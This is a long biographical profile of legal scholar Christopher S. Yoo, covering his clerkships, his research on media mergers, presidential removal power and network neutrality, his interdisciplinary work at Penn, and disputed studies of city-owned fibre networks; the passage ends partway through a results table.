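# Christopher S. Yoo: From Supreme Court Clerk to Professor of Technology Law at Penn

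## Education, clerkships and the Vanderbilt years, 1986 to 2007

Christopher S. Yoo is an American legal scholar who writes about communications networks, antitrust law, copyright and the history of presidential power. He teaches law, communication and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he holds the Imasogie professorship and founded the Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition (CTIC), according to *Christopher Yoo*, a profile by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. Before becoming a professor, he clerked for Justice Anthony M. Kennedy at the US Supreme Court.

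### Education

Yoo graduated from Harvard in 1986 and earned an M.B.A. from UCLA's Anderson School in 1991 and a law degree (J.D.) from Northwestern in 1995. *Curriculum Vitae for Christopher S. Yoo* gives these dates and lists two teaching jobs in quantitative subjects from his student years. He was a course assistant in introductory calculus at Harvard and a teaching assistant in operations management at UCLA.

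At Northwestern he graduated first in his class, which earned him the John Paul Stevens Prize, and was an associate articles editor of the law review. He spent the summers of 1993 and 1994 at the law firms Foley & Lardner and Sidley & Austin, and the autumn of 1994 with the federal prosecutors in Chicago. The summer after graduation, he worked in the Chicago office of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He lists among his legal briefs the respondent's brief in *United States v. Lopez*, from July 1994, when he was still a student. The Supreme Court ruled for the respondent the next year, holding that Congress had exceeded its power over interstate commerce by banning guns near schools.

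His first publication was a student comment, a long article written by one of a law review's own student editors. Cities and counties in California had begun to sue street gangs under public nuisance law, a branch of civil law that lets a government stop conduct that harms a whole neighbourhood. If the government wins, the judge issues an injunction that bars the people it covers from doing certain things in a certain area, and anyone who disobeys can be punished. In *The Constitutionality of Enjoining Criminal Street Gangs as Public Nuisances*, Yoo (1994) identified two constitutional problems with these injunctions. An injunction can work as a personal criminal code, making it an offence for one person to do what is lawful for everyone else on the street. And because the suit is civil, the defendant may lose protections that a criminal trial would have provided.

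On the first difficulty, Yoo expected the injunctions mostly to survive. He thought courts would probably accept their limits on association, expression and travel as reasonable, except for bans on gang insignia and hand signs, and that careful drafting could avoid vagueness, overbreadth and guilt by association. On the second, he wanted judges to decide case by case whether a defendant should have extra safeguards, such as a contested hearing or an appointed lawyer. His main prediction held up in 1997, when the California Supreme Court upheld an injunction against 38 named members of a San Jose gang. *Contrary to California Case Law, Gang Injunctions Infringe Targets' Right to Familial Association*, a later commentary, argues that California courts have never properly assessed how these orders affect family relationships.

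Northwestern also gave Yoo its Lowden-Wigmore Prize for the best law review note or comment. The gang article is the only student piece in his list of publications.

### Clerkships and appellate practice

In the United States, a law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who does research and drafting for a judge for about a year. *Judicial Assistants or Junior Judges* (Oldfather and Peppers, 2015) traces the job to 1882, when Justice Horace Gray of the Supreme Court hired a young Harvard Law School graduate. Gray paid his clerks himself until Congress provided money for "stenographic clerks" in 1886, but even then their work went beyond dictation and included debating the legal issues with him before oral argument.

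Yoo first clerked for Judge A. Raymond Randolph of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in 1995–96. That court hears many challenges to the decisions of federal agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, cable and telephone service and became the main target of Yoo's early articles. After a year in practice, he clerked for Justice Kennedy at the Supreme Court in 1997–98. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt Law professor Yoo to testify at Supreme Court confirmation hearings* (2005) confirms the Kennedy clerkship. John Yoo of the University of California, Berkeley, who also writes on presidential power, is a different person. He clerked for Justice Clarence Thomas, as the Independent Institute's *John Yoo* records.

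Supreme Court clerks usually work for an appeals court judge first. The federal judiciary's guide, *Supreme Court Procedures*, describes the typical clerk as a top graduate of one of the best law schools who has often already worked for a federal judge. Each justice has three or four clerks per term. Much of their work concerns cases that the Court will never hear. Losing parties send the Court more than 7,000 requests for review a year, and it grants only a small fraction, each on the vote of at least four of the nine justices. Many justices share the reading through what is informally called the "cert pool" (from *certiorari*, the order that brings a case up for review). They divide the petitions among themselves and then among their clerks. The clerk reads the petition, writes a short memorandum and recommends whether the Court should take the case.

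Once the Court has accepted a case, clerks help prepare questions for oral argument and discuss the case with their justice. Only the justices attend the conference where they vote. Afterwards, the clerks help draft opinions. Yoo later wrote the entry "Law Clerks" for *The Oxford Companion to American Law* (2002), and he served as clerkship adviser at Vanderbilt.

Yoo was an associate at Hogan & Hartson, a Washington law firm that is now Hogan Lovells, in 1996–97 and again in 1998–99, before and after his clerkship with Justice Kennedy. He worked in its small appellate group under John G. Roberts, Jr. When President George W. Bush nominated Roberts as Chief Justice in 2005, the Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee called Yoo as a witness. In *Testimony of Christopher S. Yoo*, Yoo (2005) said he had observed Roberts as a junior colleague, then as a law clerk watching him argue before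 the Court, and then as a professor reading his judicial opinions. He described Roberts as a lawyer who considered every possible viewpoint before deciding how to approach a case, and who became "as nervous as a school boy" before his twenty-fifth Supreme Court argument. Roberts also took clients whose positions on issues such as environmental protection and race-conscious remedies did not match what many would regard as the standard conservative view. Yoo was testifying in support of the nomination, so his account is favourable by design, but it is a first-hand description of the office where he learned appellate work.

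Two friend-of-the-court briefs on Yoo's list, in which outsiders to a lawsuit offer the judges their own arguments, date from his first period at Hogan. One, from November 1996, supported the states defending their bans on assisted suicide. The other supported the challengers in *Reno v. ACLU*, the 1997 case in which the Supreme Court struck down federal limits on indecent material online. It is the earliest item on his list that concerns the Internet, though his curriculum vitae gives it a filing date in 2014, evidently by mistake.

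### Vanderbilt, 1999 to 2007

Yoo joined the law faculty of Vanderbilt University in Nashville as an assistant professor in 1999. He became an associate professor in 2002 and a full professor in 2005. He was the founding director of the school's Technology and Entertainment Law Program from 2005 to 2007. He taught courses on telecommunications, intellectual property, antitrust and mass media law, and seminars on copyright theory and free speech.

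His first article as a Vanderbilt professor, in 2000, was a "cautionary note" on copyright and democracy. He then turned to broadcasting and cable for several years, prompted by a run of large mergers, in particular AT&T's purchase of the cable company MediaOne and AOL's combination with Time Warner. These mergers brought Internet access, cable lines and programmes under common ownership. Economists call it vertical integration when one firm owns successive stages of production. The fear was that a cable company that owned channels would shut out those of other companies.

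Antitrust scholars of the Chicago School doubted that such a company would have much reason to do so. Suppose households will pay at most $60 a month for a cable connection and its programmes, and competing independent producers supply the programmes for $20. A company with the only cable in town keeps $40 before its other costs. If it makes equally good programmes itself at the same cost, it still keeps $40. Shutting out the independents would not increase that amount, because the company already collects all it can from controlling the cable.

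The post-Chicago School later found conditions under which the result fails. A channel has to spread its fixed costs over many subscribers, so a cable company that reaches enough of the country could deprive a rival channel of the subscribers it needs by refusing to carry it. The company's own channel would then face less competition everywhere, including in towns where other companies own the cable. Both schools therefore examine the structure of the market before they condemn a merger. The firm must have real power at one stage, and the other stage must be hard for newcomers to enter.

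In *Vertical Integration and Media Regulation in the New Economy*, Yoo (2002) applied both tests to broadcasting, cable television and cable modem service. He found that all three industries lacked the structural conditions for harm, even by the standard of post-Chicago scholars, who are more suspicious of vertical integration. He added that, given the industries' cost structure, integration would probably bring efficiencies, perhaps large enough to justify it on their own. He made this second claim more cautiously ("may well"), but the case against intervention does not depend on it, because regulators have no competitive reason to stop a merger that cannot harm competition.

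Other scholars who studied the same mergers defined the market differently. Hausman, Sidak and Singer argued that fast Internet access was a separate market from slow dial-up access, and that satellite and telephone-line broadband would not arrive in time to keep cable companies in check. On those premises, integration gives a cable company the motive and the power to discriminate against content it does not own. The two sides thus disagree largely about facts, namely which services count as substitutes and how soon competitors will arrive. Yoo took up such mergers again in March 2010, when he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on the combination of Comcast and NBC Universal.

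Yoo also wrote about the FCC's regulation of television. In 2003 he published a 139-page article in the *Emory Law Journal* that questioned the agency's long commitment to free, local television. The economist Thomas W. Hazlett replied in "All Broadcast Regulation Politics Are Local", and Yoo answered him in the same journal. In a shorter piece for the magazine *Regulation*, Yoo (2005) traced the FCC's hostility to services that charge their audience from the earliest days of radio to the agency's treatment of the satellite radio companies XM and Sirius. He wrote that when scrambling made subscription television possible, the FCC moved fairly quickly to stifle it and then turned against cable.

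The economic objection to that policy is that advertisers pay for the number of people watching and have little reason to care how much they enjoy the programme, so a show that a small audience would gladly pay for may never air. The title of Yoo's full-length version of the argument, "Architectural Censorship and the FCC", makes it a point about free speech as well, because rules about the structure of an industry can affect what people get to see even if they never mention content. C. Edwin Baker, a First Amendment scholar at Penn, published a response alongside it. Yoo's *Curriculum Vitae* as of March 2019 lists a forthcoming chapter on the same question, called "Free or Fee?".

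In 2003 Yoo began to widen his work from particular media to networks in general. With Daniel F. Spulber, an economist at Northwestern, he wrote a series of articles on when the law should force the owner of a network to let others use it. One of them, in 2005, used graph theory, the branch of mathematics that treats a network as points joined by links. The approach suits regulation because opening or closing one link can redirect traffic across the whole system, so regulators who consider only a single connection may miss most of a rule's effects. His first article on network neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should not block, slow or favour traffic according to its source or content, appeared in 2004.

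Yoo returned to copyright in 2004 with "Copyright and Product Differentiation" in the *New York University Law Review*. Economists call products differentiated when they are similar enough to compete but not identical, like two detective novels. On this view, a copyright gives its owner control over one novel, but readers who dislike the price can choose another, and the profits of a successful book attract more writers to the genre. Yoo developed the theory in a 2005 book chapter and wrote again on the economics of copyright in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in January 2007. In those years he and Steven Calabresi also published further instalments of a historical study of presidential power they had begun in 1997.

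His business training shows most clearly in his articles on cable, television and copyright, which deal with fixed costs, the entry of competitors and how firms set prices. These subjects are closer to an M.B.A. syllabus than to the constitutional law of his student comment. Vanderbilt gave him a law and business research grant in 2002, and two years later he wrote "The Dynamic Interaction Between Business and Law" for *Owen Magazine*, which shares its name with the university's business school. He also brought this business perspective to his teaching. In a later Penn Law interview, *Prof. Christopher Yoo discusses researching, teaching technology law & policy*, he said that lawyers serve clients with some underlying interest, and that his students benefit from seeing how business people approach policy. Yoo first taught at Penn as a visitor in the spring of 2006 and moved there permanently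 in 2007.

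## His main books and the case against network neutrality rules

Yoo published his first book in 2008, the year after he moved to Penn. Biographies of him often mention five books, three he wrote and two he edited. Yoo lists the three he wrote as *The Unitary Executive* (2008, with Steven G. Calabresi), *Networks in Telecommunications* (2009, with Daniel F. Spulber) and *The Dynamic Internet* (2012). The two he edited are *Critical Concepts in Intellectual Property Law: Copyright* (2011), a two-volume collection that includes two of his own articles, and *Regulating the Cloud* (2015, with Jean-François Blanchette), on policy for computing infrastructure.

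### Presidents and the power to dismiss officials

The US Constitution has rules for appointing senior officials, but apart from impeachment it has none for dismissing them. According to the theory of the unitary executive, the president controls the whole executive branch and can therefore remove its officers at will. Congress has often passed laws that assume the opposite. When it created a commission to regulate the railways in 1887, it let the president dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". It used the same words for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, and the Supreme Court upheld that restriction in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

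Calabresi, a law professor at Northwestern, and Yoo studied each president from George Washington to George W. Bush. They published the work in four law review articles, nearly 500 pages in all, before turning it into a book. They concluded that presidents of every party had consistently defended their control over subordinates, even when Congress passed laws against it. In 1867, for example, Congress overrode Andrew Johnson's veto and passed the Tenure of Office Act, which required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss most officers. Johnson dismissed the secretary of war anyway, and the House impeached him. His successor, Ulysses Grant, was no ally of Johnson's but asked Congress to repeal the act, which it did in 1887.

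Courts sometimes treat a long-standing arrangement between Congress and the president as evidence of what an unclear part of the Constitution means. Under Justice Felix Frankfurter's classic 1952 test, the practice must be systematic and unbroken, and the other branch must have known of it without questioning it. Calabresi and Yoo used this reasoning to defend the presidency. If presidents kept objecting to limits on their power to remove officials, Congress cannot claim that those limits became constitutional through custom. The history therefore only has to rebut the argument that two centuries of practice have overruled the Constitution's text, because supporters of the unitary theory rest the theory itself on that text.

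The first instalment appeared in 1997 with two responses in the same issue. Martin Flaherty, in "Relearning Founding Lessons", proposed "joint accountability", under which executive officers answer to Congress as well as to the president. Defenders of the theory reply, as Alexander Hamilton argued, that voters cannot tell whom to blame when several people share responsibility. Jonathan Entin compared the removal power to a synecdoche, the figure of speech in which a part stands for the whole, arguing that scholars have let this one power stand for the entire relationship between presidents and their officials. Political consequences may deter a president from dismissing someone he has every right to dismiss, and he can use budgets and appointments to influence an official he cannot dismiss. This objection does not dispute the historical record but makes it less important.

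A later critique, "The Three Permissions" (2021) by Jane Manners and Lev Menand, argued that in the founding era a fixed term of office generally meant that the president could not remove the officer before the term ended. In 1790 Washington signed a law that gave three commissioners a fixed term to settle the states' war debts. If Manners and Menand are right, he accepted a limit on removal without protest, and historians who look only for explicit limits will miss others like it.

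The dispute reached the Supreme Court after President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of the three statutory grounds. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled for the president six to three on 29 June 2026 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts, who had headed the appellate group where Yoo once worked, wrote the majority opinion. None of the three opinions cites *The Unitary Executive*, but the majority drew on much of the same history. Roberts cited statements by early presidents from Washington to John Quincy Adams and endorsed a 1926 decision that had read the conduct of Johnson and Grant as resistance rather than acquiescence.

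Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, drew the opposite conclusion from the later record. More than a dozen presidents had worked with agencies of this kind, and the government's lawyers had found hardly any objections by presidents to those agencies' protections since the late 1800s. Abraham Lincoln signed a law that restricted his power to remove the comptroller of the currency. The majority answered that Congress had abandoned that law within a year, and that practice cannot amend the Constitution, however long it lasts. In 1983 the Court had struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years.

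Whether presidents after 1887 resisted limits on removal depends on what counts as resistance. They mostly accepted the limits if signing a bill counts as acceptance. Speeches, legal opinions and dismissals are better evidence if a president can sign a bill for its other contents and still reject the limit. Calabresi (2026), in *Justice Barrett, Trump v. Slaughter, and Presidential Removal Power*, used this latter kind of evidence and his book with Yoo to argue that Franklin Roosevelt, Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy had all called *Humphrey's Executor* bad law, bad policy or both. In another post, he named Carter, Obama and Biden as exceptions to the pattern. He also counted presidents who had either endorsed unlimited removal or read the Constitution as giving them the power to execute the laws. The second position is much weaker, since a president can hold it and still accept some limits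 on dismissal.

The majority's reasoning makes this part of the book less important than its authors might have expected, because if practice after 1887 could not validate the limits, it hardly matters whether presidents objected to them. The early history matters more, and there the criticism continues. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) faults the majority for dismissing evidence that early Congresses thought some agencies could decide matters independently of the president. The dissent's examples include the commission that managed the national debt from 1790, whose five members included the vice president and the chief justice. The president could not dismiss either of them from their main office.

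On the same day, the Court ruled five to four against the president in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged false statements. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026), Cook keeps her post because the president gave her neither sufficient notice nor a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), reads the decision as also upholding the law that protects the governors. The *Slaughter* majority had made an exception for the Federal Reserve because it follows the tradition of the early national banks, which presidents never fully controlled. This exception is hard to reconcile with a theory that places all executive power in one person. Sotomayor asked why the same reasoning should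 apply only to monetary policy.

*A President Unbound*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, says the Court adopted the unitary executive theory in *Slaughter* after rejecting it in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988. Calabresi and Yoo had attacked *Morrison* in a 2009 essay, "Remove *Morrison v. Olson*". *Morrison* upheld job protection for an independent counsel, an inferior officer who investigated senior officials. The *Slaughter* majority did not overrule *Morrison*, so it remains unclear whether protections for lower-ranking officials will survive.

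### Networks as graphs

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority in *Slaughter* but warned that presidents would now control the wide rule-making powers that Congress had given to independent agencies. His examples included the FCC, the agency at the centre of Yoo's other two books.

In *Networks in Telecommunications*, Spulber and Yoo developed their earlier articles on graph theory into a general account of when the law should make a network's owner share it. A network's nodes are the places where traffic starts, ends or changes direction, such as homes and telephone exchanges, and each link between them has its own capacity and cost. The owner looks for the cheapest way to carry all the traffic.

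This example, whose numbers do not come from the book, shows what can happen when a regulator opens one link to a rival. A company owns a network with four nodes and must carry 10 units of traffic from A to D. It can send the traffic through B, at $1 per unit on each link, or through C, at $2. Every link can carry 10 units. The company sends everything through B and pays $20. A regulator then orders it to carry 6 units for a rival between B and D. That leaves room for only 4 of the company's own units on that link, so the other 6 have to go through C.

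| Link | Cost per unit | Traffic before the order | Traffic after the order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A–B | $1 | 10 | 4 |
| B–D | $1 | 10 | 10 (4 own, 6 rival's) |
| A–C | $2 | 0 | 6 |
| C–D | $2 | 0 | 6 |
| Total cost | | $20 | $38 |

The order concerned one link, which still carries 10 units, but the traffic on every other link changed. If the regulator sets the price of access at $1 per unit, the direct cost of using B–D, the rival pays $6 for its 6 units while the network's costs rise by $18. The true cost of access at this level of traffic is therefore $3 per unit. If the company had only 4 units of its own to carry, the rival's 6 would fit on the link without displacing anything, and $1 would be the right price.

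Spulber and Yoo also distinguished several kinds of access that regulators tend to treat alike. A rival may want to resell the finished service, exchange traffic with the network, run its own services over it or rent parts of it. Each kind of access affects traffic differently and therefore has a different cost.

Supporters of mandatory access point to the local telephone line. A newcomer could not afford to lay a second line to every house, so without access to the first one there would be no competition. They can also accept the arithmetic above and conclude that the regulator should set the charge at $3. Spulber and Yoo replied that the regulator would need to know the costs and traffic of the entire network, and keep up as they change. They also argued that cheap access discourages rivals from building their own networks, which would solve the problem more permanently. This second argument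 is persuasive only where someone might build. In a rural area that can support only one network, refusing access protects a monopoly and brings no new construction.

### Network neutrality and network diversity

Network neutrality raises a similar problem. The owner of a broadband network controls the "last mile", the connection into the home that companies such as video services need to reach their customers. Yoo's 2005 article "Beyond Network Neutrality" proposed an alternative he called network diversity, in which networks may carry traffic differently and compete on those differences.

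Yoo argued that the chain of businesses that brings the Internet to a household serves consumers only as well as its least competitive stage allows. Websites and applications already faced plenty of competition, and newcomers could enter easily. The last mile, the connection to the home, had few firms and high costs of entry. Yoo concluded that neutrality rules protected the wrong stage and that policy should encourage more last-mile networks.

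Yoo also argued that neutrality rules make it harder for small networks to survive. Building a network costs nearly the same whether many or few households sign up, so the largest company has the lowest cost per customer. If the law makes all networks handle traffic identically, they can compete only on price and size, and the largest company has the advantage in both. A smaller network has a better chance if it offers something different to people who will pay more for it. Yoo imagined three coexisting networks: one for ordinary web browsing and email, one with extra security for online commerce, and one that gives priority to traffic that cannot wait, such as telephone calls. He had applied the same economics of product differentiation to copyright a year earlier.

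"Network Neutrality and the Economics of Congestion" (2006) added a separate argument about shared capacity. Suppose that an evening's large download is worth 50 cents to one customer and slows the neighbours' connections by an amount they would pay $2 to avoid. Under a flat monthly fee, the customer pays nothing extra for the download and so goes ahead. An economist would first suggest charging $2 for it, but measuring and billing everyone's use also costs money, possibly more than the congestion itself. A provider may then do better with a crude rule, such as a ban on running servers from home, because servers tend to use a lot of capacity. The ban looks like discrimination against one application, but Yoo argued that it can leave customers as a group better off, and that a general prohibition on discrimination would block such rules along with the harmful ones.

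In May 2006 Yoo debated Tim Wu, the law professor who had coined the term "network neutrality", on the website of the magazine *Legal Affairs*. Wu saw the Internet's neutral design as a main reason for its success, because anyone can offer a new application to every user without a network's permission, and users decide which applications do well. A carrier that can favour its partners makes that decision for users, and may have a motive to choose badly. For example, in 2005 the FCC had settled a case against Madison River, a telephone company that had blocked Internet calls, which competed with its own service. Wu had also answered the congestion argument in 2003, in his first article on the subject. He argued that a carrier worried about capacity should limit how much each customer uses, but not which applications they use it for.

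Yoo replied that no way of running a network is neutral in its effects. Routers that handle traffic in order of arrival work well for email, which can arrive half a second late without anyone noticing, but badly for telephone calls. He also doubted that most carriers could gain from shutting out independent applications, for the reasons he had given in his work on cable mergers. He preferred regulators to examine suspicious practices one at a time, after the fact, and to leave the rest alone. This approach would cover Madison River, but it would help a small start-up less, since the start-up might fail before the regulator finished its inquiry.

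The dispute over congestion was tested in 2007, when users discovered that Comcast, the largest US cable company, was interfering with BitTorrent, a program for sharing large files. Comcast said it was managing congestion, which made the case close to Yoo's example. By the end of 2008 it had switched to a system that slowed the heaviest users at busy times, whatever application they were using. The switch showed that Wu's remedy was practical for a large company within a few years of the debate. This weakened Yoo's argument about the cost of measurement, although it may still apply to smaller networks.

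Yoo also lists a white paper of 6 February 2006, "Promoting Broadband Through Network Diversity", prepared for the National Cable & Telecommunications Association, the cable industry's trade group. The group had a direct interest in the outcome because its members would have had to obey neutrality rules. Yoo had already published the main argument in 2004 and 2005, so it cannot have originated with the white paper, but the connection is relevant when weighing his later advocacy. That advocacy included "Hold Off on Net Neutrality", a 2007 *Washington Post* article with three co-authors, and briefs he filed in 2015 and 2018 in the lawsuits over the FCC's rules.

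### *The Dynamic Internet*

In his 2012 book Yoo extended the case from economics to the history of the network. The early Internet connected a fairly small group of universities and researchers, who knew how to use it and mostly trusted one another. By 2012 it had more than two billion users, many of whom wanted a service that simply worked and protected them from strangers. The technology had also changed. Video calls, unlike email and web pages, cannot tolerate delay. Mobile networks must divide limited radio spectrum among users who move around, so their operators manage traffic more actively than operators of wired networks do.

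Business relations between networks had also become more varied. In the early commercial Internet, small providers paid larger ones to carry their traffic, and the largest exchanged traffic without payment. Later, companies began to store copies of popular material close to users, and big video and search firms built their own networks and connected directly to last-mile providers. Some of these arrangements involved new kinds of payment. Yoo argued that regulators who wrote the original design into law would block such changes before anyone knew their value.

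But most of these changes took place while carriers still treated last-mile traffic more or less alike. Supporters of neutrality can therefore read the same history as proof that a neutral network leaves plenty of room to innovate. Yoo answered that a design's past success does not show that it will suit future uses, and that anyone who wants to ban a practice should first show that it does harm.

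Later events can also test the prediction in Yoo's argument for network diversity. Federal rules against blocking and paid priority lapsed in 2018, but specialised home networks like the three in his example did not become common. New competitors to cable appeared, notably home service over 5G mobile networks, but they mostly sell general Internet access. Widespread blocking did not follow the repeal either, though state laws and public attention gave carriers other reasons to avoid it.

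### The rules since January 2025

The FCC restored the federal rules in 2024, but on 2 January 2025 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit struck them down, holding that broadband is an "information service" and not a "telecommunications service". Federal law allows the FCC to impose the duties of a telephone company on providers of telecommunications services but not on providers of information services. The FCC had changed its classification of broadband several times, and courts had usually deferred to its latest one. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, which left the Sixth Circuit to interpret the statute itself. The court did not decide whether neutrality rules are good policy, so its ruling does not settle whether Yoo's economic arguments are right.

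The decision left the United States without federal network neutrality rules. The advocacy groups that had defended the rules announced in August 2025 that they would not appeal to the Supreme Court. The surest way to restore them is a new federal statute. Several states have their own rules. California's 2018 law bars providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic or selling priority, and in 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the state to enforce it.

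## Work at Penn across law, communication and computer science

At Penn, Yoo joined the faculties of law, communication and computer science. His case against network neutrality rules rests partly on how networks are engineered.

### Posts in three schools

When Yoo joined the law school in 2007, he also took a secondary appointment at the Annenberg School for Communication. He added another in 2010 in the engineering school's Department of Computer and Information Science. These dates come from his curriculum vitae. His earlier visit to Penn was more likely in the spring of 2006. Some biographies place it in the 2006–07 academic year, but he was still directing his programme at Vanderbilt then.

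More than half of the law school's standing faculty also hold a post in another school at Penn, according to Penn Carey Law's faculty brochure for 2024–25, but Yoo is the only law professor it lists in computer science.

Yoo became the John H. Chestnut Professor in 2011 and is now the Imasogie Professor in Law and Technology. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported that Osagie Imasogie, an investor and Penn law graduate, and his wife Losenge gave $3 million in 2019 to endow the Imasogie chair. Yoo changed chairs between July 2021, when he still used the Chestnut title in a paper, and early 2026, when a newsletter gave the new one. Several Penn web pages still show the old title.

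### The Center for Technology, Innovation and Competition

Yoo founded CTIC in the year he arrived. Its members come from the law school, the Wharton business school, Annenberg, engineering and the English department. In Penn Law's *CTIC*, an article for the centre's fifth anniversary, Yoo said that many law and technology centres take a policy position and build their programmes around people who share it. He instead tried to put two speakers on each side of a four-person panel.

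He also wanted companies to take part because he thought academics' theories often did not match the real industry. At a 2012 conference on cloud computing, managers who buy cloud services for their companies discussed what happens to their data if a provider's system fails or the police demand access. Yoo also regularly invited officials from Congress, the FCC and the antitrust agencies. The centre holds many of its events every year or so. CTIC (2026) announced its twelfth roundtable for lawyers and computer scientists and its fifteenth patent law conference with Waseda University in Tokyo.

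The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, is one of CTIC's disclosed funders. Penn Law's *CTIC receives $350,000 grant from John S. and James L. Knight Foundation* describes a project on the economics of digital platforms, led by Yoo and the economist Rakesh Vohra. The project covered vertical integration, which Yoo had studied in the cable industry in 2002, and the platforms' growing reliance on algorithms and data.

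### A joint degree in law and engineering

Since 2013 Yoo has co-directed a programme in which students earn a law degree and a master's degree in engineering. The programme takes four years, while the two degrees would usually take five if earned separately, three for law and two for engineering. Penn Today explained at the launch that students typically spend the first year in the law school and the second in the engineering school. In the last two years they take courses in both, including one on technology and policy taught by professors from each school. They also complete 70 hours of unpaid legal work. The Daily Pennsylvanian (2013) reported that the first class would start in the autumn of 2014.

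The programme has two versions. One leads to a master's in computer and information technology and requires no technical background. The other leads to a master's in engineering and is meant for students with a strong technical background. CTIC offers scholarships towards the cost of the extra year. According to Penn Law, one early recipient had an undergraduate degree in English literature and took the first version.

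### NEBULA

Jonathan Smith, the computer scientist who led the new degree with Yoo, had already worked with him on NEBULA. The US National Science Foundation funded this project from 2010 to 2013 as one of several attempts to redesign the Internet. Its designers expected people to keep more of their data and programs in distant data centres, which would require more secure and reliable connections.

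On today's Internet, a sender usually cannot choose which networks carry a message or check the route afterwards. Under NEBULA, every network along a route had to agree to carry the traffic, and each packet of data carried cryptographic proof of that agreement and of the path it had taken. A hospital could use such a system to send patients' records only over networks that met its privacy obligations.

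Yoo and 19 co-authors published two overview papers on the design, in 2013 and 2014. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order does not show who did what. His other work from those years suggests that a lawyer was useful in connecting the technology to contracts. A contract to carry data only over certain networks is worth little if the customer cannot tell whether the carrier kept to it. In the anniversary article, Yoo said that he was increasingly finding a role for contract theory in deciding what arrangements people can make and how the technology must support them. He developed the subject in a 2015 book chapter, "Cloud Computing, Contractibility, and Network Architecture".

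He also wrote long law review articles about engineering concepts. "Protocol Layering and Internet Policy" (2013) is about how the Internet's functions are divided into layers, each of which uses the one below without depending on how it works internally.

### The finances of city-owned fibre networks

A city can lay its own fibre-optic cable to homes and sell Internet service in competition with private companies. This adds a last-mile network, which Yoo argued in his articles on network neutrality that policy should encourage. Most cities pay for the network by issuing bonds, which they expect to repay from subscribers' fees.

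In *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (2017), Yoo and Timothy Pfenninger, then a law student at Penn, examined whether those fees were high enough. They identified 88 city projects, but only 20 reported their broadband finances separately from the city's electricity business. For these 20, they calculated net present value from 2010 to 2014. This method adds up the cash going into and out of a project but gives less weight to later money, because lenders charge interest for waiting.

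Eleven of the 20 networks had negative cash flow. Seven of the other nine would have needed more than 60 years to recover their costs. Only two were on course to do so within the 30 to 40 years a network was expected to last, and one of them served an industrial city with few residents.

The most serious objection concerned the networks' age. In *Correcting Community Fiber Fallacies* (2017), Christopher Mitchell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which supports city networks, pointed out that about half of them were unfinished or had been in business for three years or less. Connecting a new subscriber costs about $1,000, which takes years to recover. Chattanooga, Tennessee, added about 60,000 subscribers in the period and spent nearly $60 million connecting them, so its rapid growth made its accounts look worse. Mitchell was wrong to object that depreciation, an accounting charge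 for ageing equipment, distorted the results, because Yoo and Pfenninger had removed it from their figures.

Other critics thought the study was wrong to judge city networks by their profits. Brookings' *New report swings and misses on communities and next generation broadband* compared fibre to airports and museums, which cities build without expecting a profit. It added that when very fast service arrives in a town, the price of slower plans falls, by an estimated $27 a month for a 100-megabit connection. Households that stay with the cable company also save, but the city network's accounts don't include that saving. Yoo's argument for last-mile competition gives him a reason to count it. New America's *Christopher Yoo’s Municipal Broadband Report Misleads on Viability* (2017) reported that schools and libraries in Lafayette, Louisiana, had cut their monthly telecommunications bill from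 $20,000 to about $1,000.

Replying in *Point, Counterpoint*, Yoo and Pfenninger conceded two errors. They had wrongly said that Chattanooga, Lafayette and Wilson, North Carolina, faced large final payments on their debts, and they had included a network in Fayetteville, Tennessee, that was partly made of older cable. Removing it left 19 projects. They defended the rest, saying that the networks ranged from new to 12 years old and that adding data for 2015 and 2016 hardly changed the results for the three disputed cities. They also maintained that a city must repay its lenders whatever other benefits a network brings. This is true, but it means their figures measure cost, which a city still has to weigh against those benefits. Three years later the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (2020) complained that they had never corrected the paper itself.

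Mitchell also wrote that large cable and telephone companies support CTIC. He saw a slight bias in their favour in the study but said he was not accusing its authors of corruption. He did not name the companies or say how much they gave. Yoo and Pfenninger answered that no corporate interests had supported the study. Their answer does not cover the centre's general funding, which Mitchell had described.

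A second version, *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, 2021), addressed the objection about age. It covered all 15 projects from 2011 or earlier that had complete separate accounts, and followed each from its first loan until 2019 or until it closed. Yoo and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* in January 2022.

They began with the cash each network had actually received and spent, including construction and loan repayments but leaving out transfers from the city's other funds. At some point in its life, every one of the 15 had run short and needed outside money or easier terms on its debt. Only Chattanooga and Wilson were on course to cover their costs by the date their original debt fell due. Ten had either lost cash over the previous three years or already closed or been sold at a loss. (The paper's summary puts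 this share at 73%, but its detailed results give 67%.)

The second calculation, also based on net present value, compared the original cost of the network with the cash from running it and ignored later spending on equipment. Seven of the 15 passed this easier test. The choice of method matters most for Lafayette, whose service earned money but which spent about $29 million more on equipment between 2007 and 2016 than it had forecast.

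| Network | Total cash flow to 2019 | Years to break even, actual cash | Years to break even, net present value | Years until original debt falls due |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chattanooga | $68.6 million | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| Wilson | −$4.7 million | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Lafayette | −$44.6 million | 62 | 5 | 13 |
| Monticello, Minnesota | −$16.7 million | never | 16,461 | 12 |

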